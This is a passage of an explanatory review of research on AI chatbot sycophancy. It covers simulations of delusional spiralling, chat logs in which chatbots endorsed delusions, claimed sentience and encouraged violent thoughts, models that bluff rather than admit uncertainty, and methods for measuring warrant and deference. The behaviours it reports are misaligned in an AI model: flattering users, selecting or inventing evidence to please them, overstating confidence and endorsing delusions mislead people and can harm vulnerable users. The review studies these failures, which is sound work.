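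The researchers also found that agreeable chatbots made people more extreme and certain through their one-sided choice of facts, whereas validation made people enjoy the conversation. If that holds generally, an assistant could keep much of what people like about agreement without the one-sided choice of facts that distorts their views.

Not every experiment finds that agreement changes opinions. Naveed and Fain detected no difference in how often their four chatbots changed people's minds about policy. In an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, Conlon and Schwardmann (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026) found that advice from an AI moved people, on average, away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts they surveyed had predicted the opposite. The AI was measurably sycophantic, in that it flattered people and offered more considerations on their side than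 on the other, but it still gave them enough new information to temper their choices. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect.

So an agreeable assistant can be better than none but worse than a less agreeable one. In these decisions, the benefit came from the information in the advice, and sycophancy reduced that benefit. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants didn't prefer greater sycophancy, unlike the people in the *Science* experiments. People may want agreement more when discussing their own behaviour towards a friend than when choosing between options in a study.

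### How a rational person could spiral

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) opens with his case and examines whether a person has to reason badly to end up like this.

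They answer with a simulation. The user wants to know whether a vaccine is safe and starts out undecided, at 50%. She is an ideal Bayesian, which means that she changes her confidence by exactly the amount that the laws of probability require, given what she believes about her source. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The more confident she is that the vaccine is dangerous, the more likely she is to say so.
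2. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each one points towards the truth 60% of the time.
3. The chatbot tells her about one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one says whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent something.
4. She updates her confidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial, and the next round begins.

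One alarming report multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which takes her only from 50% to 60% confidence that the vaccine is dangerous. But if she sees 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones, she passes 99%. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each rate of sycophancy.

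Users almost never spiralled with an impartial chatbot. They did so significantly more often even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users spiralled, because the chatbot reinforced whichever opinion they happened to voice first. A chatbot that made things up at random also misled people, but less often, because its inventions didn't follow the user's beliefs.

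Chandra and colleagues then stopped the sycophantic chatbot from inventing anything. Spirals became less common but didn't disappear, because the chatbot could still choose which true headline to mention. Suppose the vaccine is safe and, as in their model, each of two headlines has a 60% chance of being reassuring. When the user says the vaccine is dangerous, the chatbot can find an alarming headline unless both are reassuring, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. She therefore hears an alarming headline 64% of the time. When she says it is safe, she hears one only if both headlines are alarming, which happens 16% of the time.

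An undecided user voices each opinion equally often, so she hears alarming headlines 40% of the time, just as she would from an impartial chatbot. But if chance makes her 80% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she hears them 54% of the time. Once she is more than about 71% sure, most of the true headlines she hears push her further from the truth. Hearing three more alarming headlines than reassuring ones is enough to take her past that level.

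### Why a warning helps but doesn't remove the risk

Chandra and colleagues tested whether a user who knew about sycophancy would discount the chatbot's agreement, as one might expect. They gave the user a full account of how the chatbot worked, except for how often it was sycophantic. She had to work that out from its replies while also working out whether the vaccine was safe.

The warning helps a lot. If the chatbot flatters her nearly all the time, she notices that its reports keep matching her opinions, so she ignores them and stays undecided. A chatbot that flatters her in, say, three replies out of ten is harder to deal with, because most of its reports are real information and she would be wrong to ignore them. When it agrees with her, she can't tell from a single reply whether it is flattering her or she is right. Sometimes a run of flattering replies and misleading headlines looks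 just like honest support. The risk therefore stayed higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements didn't remove the risk for warned users either. For them, a chatbot that selected true headlines was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

The remaining risk is small, though. When a person understands a source and reasons correctly about it, the conclusions they hold with 99% confidence will be wrong about one time in a hundred. So the warned user's chance of becoming 99% sure of the false answer is at most about 1%, averaged over the rates of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when there are so many users, and quote Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

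People also learn much less from a real warning than the simulated user knows. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a great mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic, but they kept spiralling.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated user learns about the vaccine only from the chatbot, not from a doctor, her family or the news. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models a user who also gets outside evidence, and finds that strong, genuine evidence can reverse a spiral. How often real people spiral will depend partly on whether they still talk to anyone else; Torres, for example, had cut off his family.

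Each reply in the simulation also reports a new piece of evidence, whereas real chatbots often repeat or rephrase what they have already said. A sensible person wouldn't treat that repetition as new evidence, though some people might.

The rate of sycophancy is uncertain too. Chandra and colleagues put it at 50% to 70% for leading models, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues. But Batista and Griffiths report that, in the same tests, models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot selects evidence to please someone over a hundred rounds.

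Chandra and colleagues call their ideal reasoner an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. But a person who never changes their mind can't spiral, though they can't learn anything from the chatbot either. The simulation shows that spiralling doesn't require stupidity or wishful thinking, but it can't show how common spirals are or whether sycophancy caused any particular one.

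### What the chat logs add

Chandra and colleagues report that a support organisation called the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion by early 2026, and they cite reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the complete logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, many of them from that organisation. The logs contain 391,562 messages, so the researchers used a language model to label them and checked a sample by hand.

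More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. One user, who came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that they had to kill its employees, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

In these logs, chatbots endorsed delusions, but the sample contains only people who came to harm. Without logs from similar people who weren't harmed, nobody can tell how much of the sycophancy was unusual. The users might also have become deluded without a chatbot. Television and radio have long featured in people's delusions without necessarily causing them.

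Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of messages to study influence in these 19 people's conversations. They compared a statistical model in which only the user influences the chatbot with one in which each influences the other, and the second fitted much better. A delusional message from the user had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence was from the chatbot's earlier messages to its own later ones, so once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

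Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that timing can't prove causation, since something else, such as a sleepless week, could drive both sides of the conversation. An experiment could settle the question, but they consider running one unethical. They also note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so although the chatbot's endorsements were unwarranted, a flat correction might not have helped the user.

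Even the name "AI psychosis" is disputed. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) questions the label but accepts that sycophancy can detach a person's beliefs from those of other people. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which they consider a broader term that names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

### Three weeks of comfort

Most users never go through anything like this, and many find agreeable chatbots comforting. Ibrahim and colleagues provide the best test of the value of that comfort because they compared an agreeable chatbot with their neutral one and followed people for three weeks.

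After one conversation about a personal problem, people felt that the agreeable chatbot understood them better, recognized their strengths more and left them more certain about what to do, but they didn't find it more informative. When another 500 people tried unlabeled agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

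The three-week trial divided 1,364 people into four groups. People in three of the groups each had 12 conversations with one of the chatbots, and the fourth group used none. The conversations covered topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the agreeable chatbot felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral one, and were more inclined to act on its advice. But their general mood was no better than that of people with the other chatbots, they felt no better understood by other people, and they were no more open to being wrong. Such improvements often follow when a friend makes someone feel understood.

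People with the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group), although they spent as much time with other people as before. The researchers suggest that the chatbot raised the standard of understanding people expected from others. People in the neutral group felt better understood by those around them than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the agreeable group the gap was only 0.13. The effect on satisfaction is small and was preregistered as exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

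The two chatbots had the same instructions about tone, so the extra comfort must have come from the affirmation, though not necessarily from unwarranted affirmation. The neutral chatbot's second pass removed validating language of every kind, which would include "that sounds exhausting" said to someone who is exhausted. That sympathy is warranted, so an assistant that puts warrant first could offer it. The trial doesn't show how much of the comfort would remain if a chatbot kept the warranted sympathy and dropped only the agreement that the user's story didn't support.

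### Therapy, company and corrected beliefs

Trials of therapy chatbots show larger benefits. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a generative AI chatbot than people on a waiting list. This is good evidence that the chatbot helped, but not good evidence that flattery was the reason. Unlike people on the waiting list, the chatbot's users got attention, exercises to practise and a sense that treatment had begun, and any of these could explain the difference.

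Researchers can rule out some explanations by giving the comparison group something to do. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which measures loneliness among other things, one group chats with the companion app Replika for 21 days while the other plays word games. The word games control for time spent, but they offer no company. To isolate the effect of unwarranted content, a trial would need two equally warm and attentive chatbots, only one of which told people things it had no grounds for.

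The source of the benefit is easier to see when a chatbot corrects a false belief. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by arguing against those theories. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, customers also did better with the chatbot that told them the truth about the products.

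None of these trials tests a case like the runner's, in which a false belief might help the person who holds it, so they can't show that unwarranted reassurance never helps. But so far the clearest practical benefits have come from information, while the clearest benefit of agreement has been that people feel better at the end of a conversation.

### Longer use

Most of these experiments lasted for one conversation and measured what people intended to do. Someone who tells a researcher that they won't apologise to a friend may still do so the next day. Longer use could make people less susceptible, since a user whose assistant has praised several bad ideas may stop believing its praise. It could also make them more susceptible, if they gradually stop asking anyone else. The three-week trial was too short to show which happens, and its chatbots, unlike many commercial ones, remembered nothing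 between conversations.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with AI characters, twice over about a year. It found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, and that less contact with other people accounted for the link. In the three-week trial, by contrast, people with the agreeable chatbot saw others as much as before, so any withdrawal may take longer to develop.

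But these users weren't assigned to a companion, and people whose friendships are already fading may rely more on one. Only 439 of the users, or 37%, answered the second survey, and the statistical correction for this depends on assumptions about the people who left. The survey also didn't compare agreeable companions with franker ones, so it can't show whether users would have been better off with a companion that sometimes disagreed with them.

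## Can warrant be measured without an answer key?

A developer can measure approval by adding a thumbs-up button. To measure warrant, someone has to judge how well the evidence supports what an assistant says. This is easiest when the answers can be checked, but even then the usual way of marking tests leaves out something important.

### Calibration

An answer key shows which answers are right. To see whether an assistant is also well calibrated, researchers group its answers by stated confidence and check whether that confidence matches the share of right answers in each group. If only 55 of 100 answers given with 80% confidence are right, the assistant is overconfident, and users should discount its "80%".

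Luck affects a measure of calibration less than it affects a judgment of a single case. The praise for the bakery plan looked like good advice after the landlord cut the rent. But if an assistant tells 100 bakers that they each have a 90% chance of making a profit and only 40 do, it is poorly calibrated, even if a few of those 40 made a profit only because their rent was cut.

A calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and is just as well calibrated. The Brier score distinguishes them. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the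 second 0.09.

The Brier score also rewards honesty about confidence. Someone who is 70% sure of rain can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if they say 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 if they claim to be certain.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't score confidence. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model with even a 20% chance of being right does better by guessing. Tests of science knowledge, mathematics and programming all work this way, according to *why ai keeps making up facts*, a summary from the United Nations University.

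*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students guessing on a hard exam. It argues that false statements first arise because a model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will produce some of each. Later training could reduce the errors, but developers tune their models to do well on tests that score "I don't know" the same as a mistake.

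Consider a model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score if errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses when unsure | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | −28 |
| Admits when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The last column uses the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose. The test's instructions state a confidence threshold, *t*, and each error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average:

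*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for an error is 3 points, so a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, one of the paper's authors points out that the threshold could change with the context. It might be 50% for a pub quiz, with a penalty of 1, and 99% for the dose of a drug, with a penalty of 99.

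Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing tests are scored, because those tests dominate the leaderboards. A separate test for hallucination would do little if developers kept competing on the old ones.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters also often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. A developer who replaced user approval with a count of correct answers would still reward bluffing.

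Researchers can also test for bluffing with questions the model cannot answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) uses questions about invented things, obscure facts and events after the model's training, and questions that lack necessary context. It measures how often a model declines to answer, how often it makes something up, and how well calibrated it is when it answers.

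### How far a recommendation holds

Arithmetic shows that the bakery plan loses $1,500 a month, but not what the user should do instead. If they ask whether a first-time baker should rent a shop or start with a market stall, no answer key covers the question, and nobody will ever see how the option they turned down would have gone.

Vardi and Sedoc propose a way to assess a recommendation's warrant without an answer key. They borrow from philosophers who think a belief is better founded if it would stay true in a wider range of circumstances. Similarly, Vardi and Sedoc hold that a recommendation has more warrant if it holds across a wider range of reasonable variations of the question. They can't observe this directly, so they ask a model many versions of the question and record when its recommendation changes.

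| Test | Bakery example | Category if the recommendation flips |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same question ten times | The original question | No Warrant |
| Reword it without changing the decision | List the stall first, or ask which choice is worse | No Warrant |
| Narrow the situation | Ask about first-time bakers who already supply three cafés | Conditional Warrant |
| Broaden it or move to a related one | Ask about anyone starting a food business, or about florists | Basic Warrant |

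The earliest test that produces a flip decides the category, and a recommendation that never flips has Strong Warrant.

If the assistant keeps recommending the stall when the question is repeated or reworded, but recommends the shop to bakers who already supply cafés, its advice has Conditional Warrant. It may still be good advice, but the change shows that users need to consider whether they already have regular buyers before following it. A better reply would be "Start with a stall, unless you already have regular buyers." A baker can still rely on advice that holds for every kind of baker but not for florists, though a florist shouldn't use it.

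### How well the tests worked

Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on 100 either/or questions covering 22 topics from real chatbot conversations. One language model wrote the variations and seven models answered them. GPT-5.6 Sol received No Warrant on 25 questions and Strong Warrant on 36. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, received No Warrant on 81.

A model's stated confidence did not reliably predict whether its answer would change when the researchers repeated or reworded a question. Two models said they were 100% confident about whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 at a 1,000-seat venue, but both changed their answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet its answer never changed.

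To test whether the categories are meaningful, Vardi and Sedoc used another 40 questions, in ten sets of four. Experts wrote or checked each set so that it contained one question for each category. The table shows average scores for three of the six models, from 0 for No Warrant to 3 for Strong Warrant.

| Experts' category | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Warrant | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
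| Conditional | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Basic | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Strong | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Exact matches | 60% | 55% | 30% |

Chance would produce 25% exact matches, so the method works fairly well with the stronger models and hardly at all with the weakest. On the questions where the experts had a preferred answer, every model that passed the repeat and rewording checks had chosen that answer. This is encouraging, but ten questions per category is a small test.

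The researchers compared the categories for the 100 everyday questions with how much people agreed. About 21 people answered each question without seeing any model's reply. Stronger warrant went with greater agreement for all seven models, and the link was statistically significant for six, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.59. Most of the predictive power came from the early tests, and broadening the question added little.

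### A steady answer can be wrong

A model could recommend the market stall under every variation because it learned a prejudice against shops. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that such a "stubborn" model could get Strong Warrant for everything, and that asking it more questions wouldn't expose the mistake. They suggest first testing a model on varied questions to see whether it gives nearly all of them the same category. That test would miss a model that is stubborn only about bakeries.

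The method can also be too strict, because a single flip fails a test. A model that gives the same answer 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of flipping at least once in ten repeats. The researchers count the flips, so a user could treat one flip in ten differently from five.

Using human agreement to validate the method could also make popularity the standard again. These people weren't rating replies and had no stake in the answers, so their agreement isn't user approval. But models learn from human writing, so a common mistake could produce both a large majority among people and a steady recommendation from a model. The correlation between the two would then make a shared prejudice look like warrant.

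People can also agree less than the evidence warrants. When asked whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, they split 14 to 8, although the evidence overwhelmingly points to coal. All seven models gave answers that held up when the question was repeated and reworded. Vardi and Sedoc expect only an imperfect link between warrant and agreement, and on this question popular opinion would have been a poor test of the models. The experts' 40 questions are therefore better evidence for the method than the larger survey.

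### When agreement is sycophancy

Vardi and Sedoc's variations don't include a user who is excited about renting a shop. Excitement doesn't change which option is better, so a recommendation that flips because of it has failed in much the same way as one that flips with the order of the options. But agreeing with an excited user isn't always a fault, since the user may be right.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

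1. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a hope or an objection.
2. The reply moves towards that cue.
3. The move makes the reply epistemically worse, for example by dropping a needed correction or overstating the evidence.

Suppose the user says, "I'm sure this bakery will make money." If the assistant agrees, it meets all three conditions. If it acknowledges the work that went into the plan and then explains the monthly loss, it is friendly without leaving out anything it should say. If the user adds that the landlord has cut the rent by $2,000, and the assistant now forecasts a $500 profit, it has moved towards the user's view for a good reason.

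A reply can meet the third condition without containing a false sentence. Li and colleagues count replies as meeting it if they build on a doubtful assumption or leave out alternatives the user needs to know about. An example is the reply that puts the bakery's imaginary profit into a loan application.

These conditions clarify what someone has to judge, but deciding whether agreement made a reply worse still requires knowing roughly what the evidence supports, which is the original problem. The researchers have tried the rule on 48 examples and call the results preliminary. It would be useful to know whether the rule helps the experts who disagreed so widely in the survey by Ye and colleagues.

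### Changing to a right answer for a bad reason

When an answer key exists, researchers can check whether a model changes its answer for the better. In SycEval, the test behind Chandra and colleagues' estimate of how sycophantic leading models are, researchers challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. UNU's *How Sycophancy Shapes the Reliability of Large Language Models* reports that 58% of responses moved towards the user. About 44% of responses changed from wrong to right, which SycEval calls "progressive" sycophancy, and about 15% changed from right to wrong, which it calls "regressive" sycophancy. About three-quarters of the changes counted as sycophancy were therefore corrections.

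Those corrections aren't necessarily a good sign. A model that gives in to every objection will improve when the user is right and get worse when the user is wrong. Its improvements, like the lucky praise, would be good results without good reasons behind them. To find out whether the model responded to reasons, a researcher would have to vary the quality of the objection. SycEval did vary the style, and objections that cited a source produced the most changes from right to wrong. A genuine citation should count for something, but these supported false answers.

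The three models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The distinction still matters, because training a model never to change its answer would stop it from correcting wrong answers as well as from abandoning right ones.

### Comparing a shift with the evidence for it

A user's opinion can be evidence. If a plumber tells an assistant that a noise comes from the boiler, the assistant should take that seriously, but it is hard to work out how much it should change its view.

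In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of an opinion from the added effect of attributing it to the user. They ask a model for a probability given some evidence alone, then given the same evidence and an unnamed person's opinion, and then given the same evidence and opinion, with the opinion coming from the user. If the probability moves further when the opinion is the user's, that suggests the model is deferring to the user.

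They also check the model against its own estimates. Suppose it gives a bakery a 30% chance of surviving for two years. It then learns that a café has placed a standing order, which it thinks 60% of surviving bakeries would have and 20% of failing ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of survival should now be:

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 56%

If the model's estimate is 58% when nobody has given an opinion, 62% when a stranger is optimistic and 80% when the user is, then 18 points of the increase come from the optimist being the user rather than a stranger. The 80% estimate is also 24 points higher than the café's order justifies by the model's own estimates.

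This method needs no answer key, so Atwell and colleagues could use it on moral judgments and on forecasts of how conversations would end. The method is limited because a model can be consistent and wrong. If the café's order is no more common among bakeries that survive, 56% is too high, even if the model calculated it carefully. Users may also know more about their own lives than an unnamed stranger does, in which case their opinions deserve extra weight.

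Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy sometimes made models *more* consistent with Bayes' rule. A model that responds too weakly to evidence might estimate 45% for the bakery when the correct figure is 56%, and an optimistic user could push it to 56%. They call this being right for the wrong reason. A test that measured only the final error would count the push as an improvement.

The Pander Score avoids calculating the justified shift by trying to make it zero. Botas and colleagues chose claims about which an ordinary user was unlikely to know anything that a model didn't. Two language models then checked whether each request contained new evidence, and the researchers dropped any request that either model flagged. The checkers rarely found new evidence, but when they did, they often disagreed about which requests contained it, so a few of the remaining requests may have given a model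 some reason to shift.

The researchers also had to turn ordinary prose into a probability, so they asked language models how much the writer of each reply would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true. When the models scored the same replies against a claim and against its opposite, the two probabilities added up to within about 3 percentage points of 100% on average. This method gives a workable measure of expressed confidence, the numerator of DeVilling's ratio, but evidential support, the denominator, is still harder to measure.

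Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, do without language models as judges. They add opposite hints to the same question, such as "I'm certain it's true" and "I'm certain it isn't", and require a one-word answer. The score is:

log₁₀(rate of "yes" when the hint favours yes / rate of "yes" when it favours no)

A model that says yes 60% of the time after one hint and 30% after the other scores log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A model whose answers don't change with the hint scores 0, and one whose answers shift against the user scores below 0.

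On Reddit disputes, the six models tested averaged between 0.13 and 0.52. When asked which of two answers was better, Mistral Large 3 averaged 1.35, equivalent to choosing an answer about 22 times as often when the hint favoured it. Language models do this same task when they stand in for human raters, so a judge that can see what the user hopes to hear may reproduce the bias it is supposed to detect.

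Telling the models not to be sycophantic worked unevenly and made some of them worse. Having them consider what they would say if the user had hinted the opposite worked much better. On debate questions with strongly worded hints, this reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. It also pushed Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against users, further in that direction. A user can try something similar by asking the same question in a new conversation while pretending to hold the opposite view.

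All three methods measure whether an assistant's answers are independent of its user, which is only part of warrant. An assistant that gave everyone the same invented wholesale price for flour would do well on them.

### Whether warmth counts as sycophancy

Much of what users like in an assistant's reply is its manner, and researchers disagree about whether that counts as sycophancy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) count some of it in *ELEPHANT*, drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. On their account, an assistant is socially sycophantic when it protects the user's face too much, even if it never agrees with a false claim.

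They used a language model to check whether replies validated the user's feelings or views, were indirect about what to do, or accepted the user's framing of the problem. They then compared replies from 11 models with people's replies to the same requests for advice.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user | 72% | 22% |
| Avoided direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

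Training may encourage models to validate users and to answer indirectly. In the human preference datasets that the researchers examined, the preferred replies were more validating and more indirect than the rejected ones, but not significantly more accepting of the user's framing.

But the people who answered weren't necessarily right to be so blunt. In one request, a married woman with a baby said she wanted more confidence in making friends. A human suggested a mother-and-baby group, while a model began by saying that her feelings were completely normal. That counts as validation, but it may well have been true and welcome. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that whether such replies are appropriate depends heavily on context.

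They have a better test for moral disputes, which presents each side separately, as Naveed and Fain's did. Reddit readers had judged only one person in each dispute to be not at fault, but on average the models cleared both people in 48% of the disputes. Human norms of politeness can't explain that. Still, a model that takes each one-sided account as true could reach different verdicts without any tendency to please users. Its mistake would be to give a firm verdict from one side's account.

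A single score can also combine different faults. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted a model to agree out of friendliness, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A classifier given only the replies identified the type of agreement 57.8% of the time, although the model's internal activity separated the types perfectly. If the same holds for other models, two assistants with equal scores could need different fixes.

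### The same verdict in kinder words

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that scores like ELEPHANT's penalise a good way of disagreeing. Psychologists call wording "receptive" when it shows that the speaker has considered the other person's view, for example by acknowledging it or pointing out common ground. A receptive critic can still say that someone behaved badly.

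The researchers took Reddit comments that told a poster they were in the wrong and had a language model rewrite them more receptively without changing the verdict. A check found the same verdict in 97.9% of the rewrites. But the rewrites scored much higher for social sycophancy than the originals, mostly because nearly all of them now counted as validating or positive.

This is good evidence that the scores depend on manner as well as substance. But the check counted a mild and a harsh "you're in the wrong" as the same verdict, and receptive wording includes hedges such as "I think" and "in some cases". If the evidence against the poster was strong, some rewrites may have understated it, and part of the rise in the scores could come from that understatement.

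Isley and colleagues then showed original replies and receptive rewrites to 200 people. Participants rated the rewritten Reddit comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. The preference was slightly stronger among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy for the poster doesn't explain it. However, many Reddit comments are rude, which makes them easy to improve on. When the originals came from language models, which are usually more polite, participants rated the rewrites only 0.13 points higher.

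### Pleasing people and being right

These results weaken the idea that an assistant has to choose between pleasing people and being right. People may dislike a correction because it is curt, and a developer can fix that without changing its content. Curtness may partly explain the low ratings for Naveed and Fain's most accurate chatbot.

Making an assistant kinder can change its judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models for warmth made them less accurate. Isley and colleagues found a similar risk when they only asked the model for receptive wording. They compared its verdict when the user described a dispute in the first person with its verdict on a neutral, third-person account. On their measure, a score of 0.5 means the user's involvement made no difference overall, and a higher score means the model judged the user more leniently.

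| | Usual reply | Told to be receptive | Judged first, then reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.56 means softer verdicts outnumbered harsher ones by 12 percentage points. In the last column, each model wrote its reply first, then reworded it while keeping to its original judgment. This made both models much more receptive and left their verdicts almost unchanged. For the bakery plan, the assistant would work out the $1,500 loss before deciding how to break the news.

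The method has so far worked on two models and one kind of problem, and it protects the first judgment whether or not that judgment is sound. It also leaves some of the conflict in place. In the *Science* experiments, people preferred replies that took their side. Isley and colleagues compared two ways of telling someone they were wrong, but the people choosing between them weren't the ones at fault, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the baker would prefer a kind correction to being told that the plan will work.
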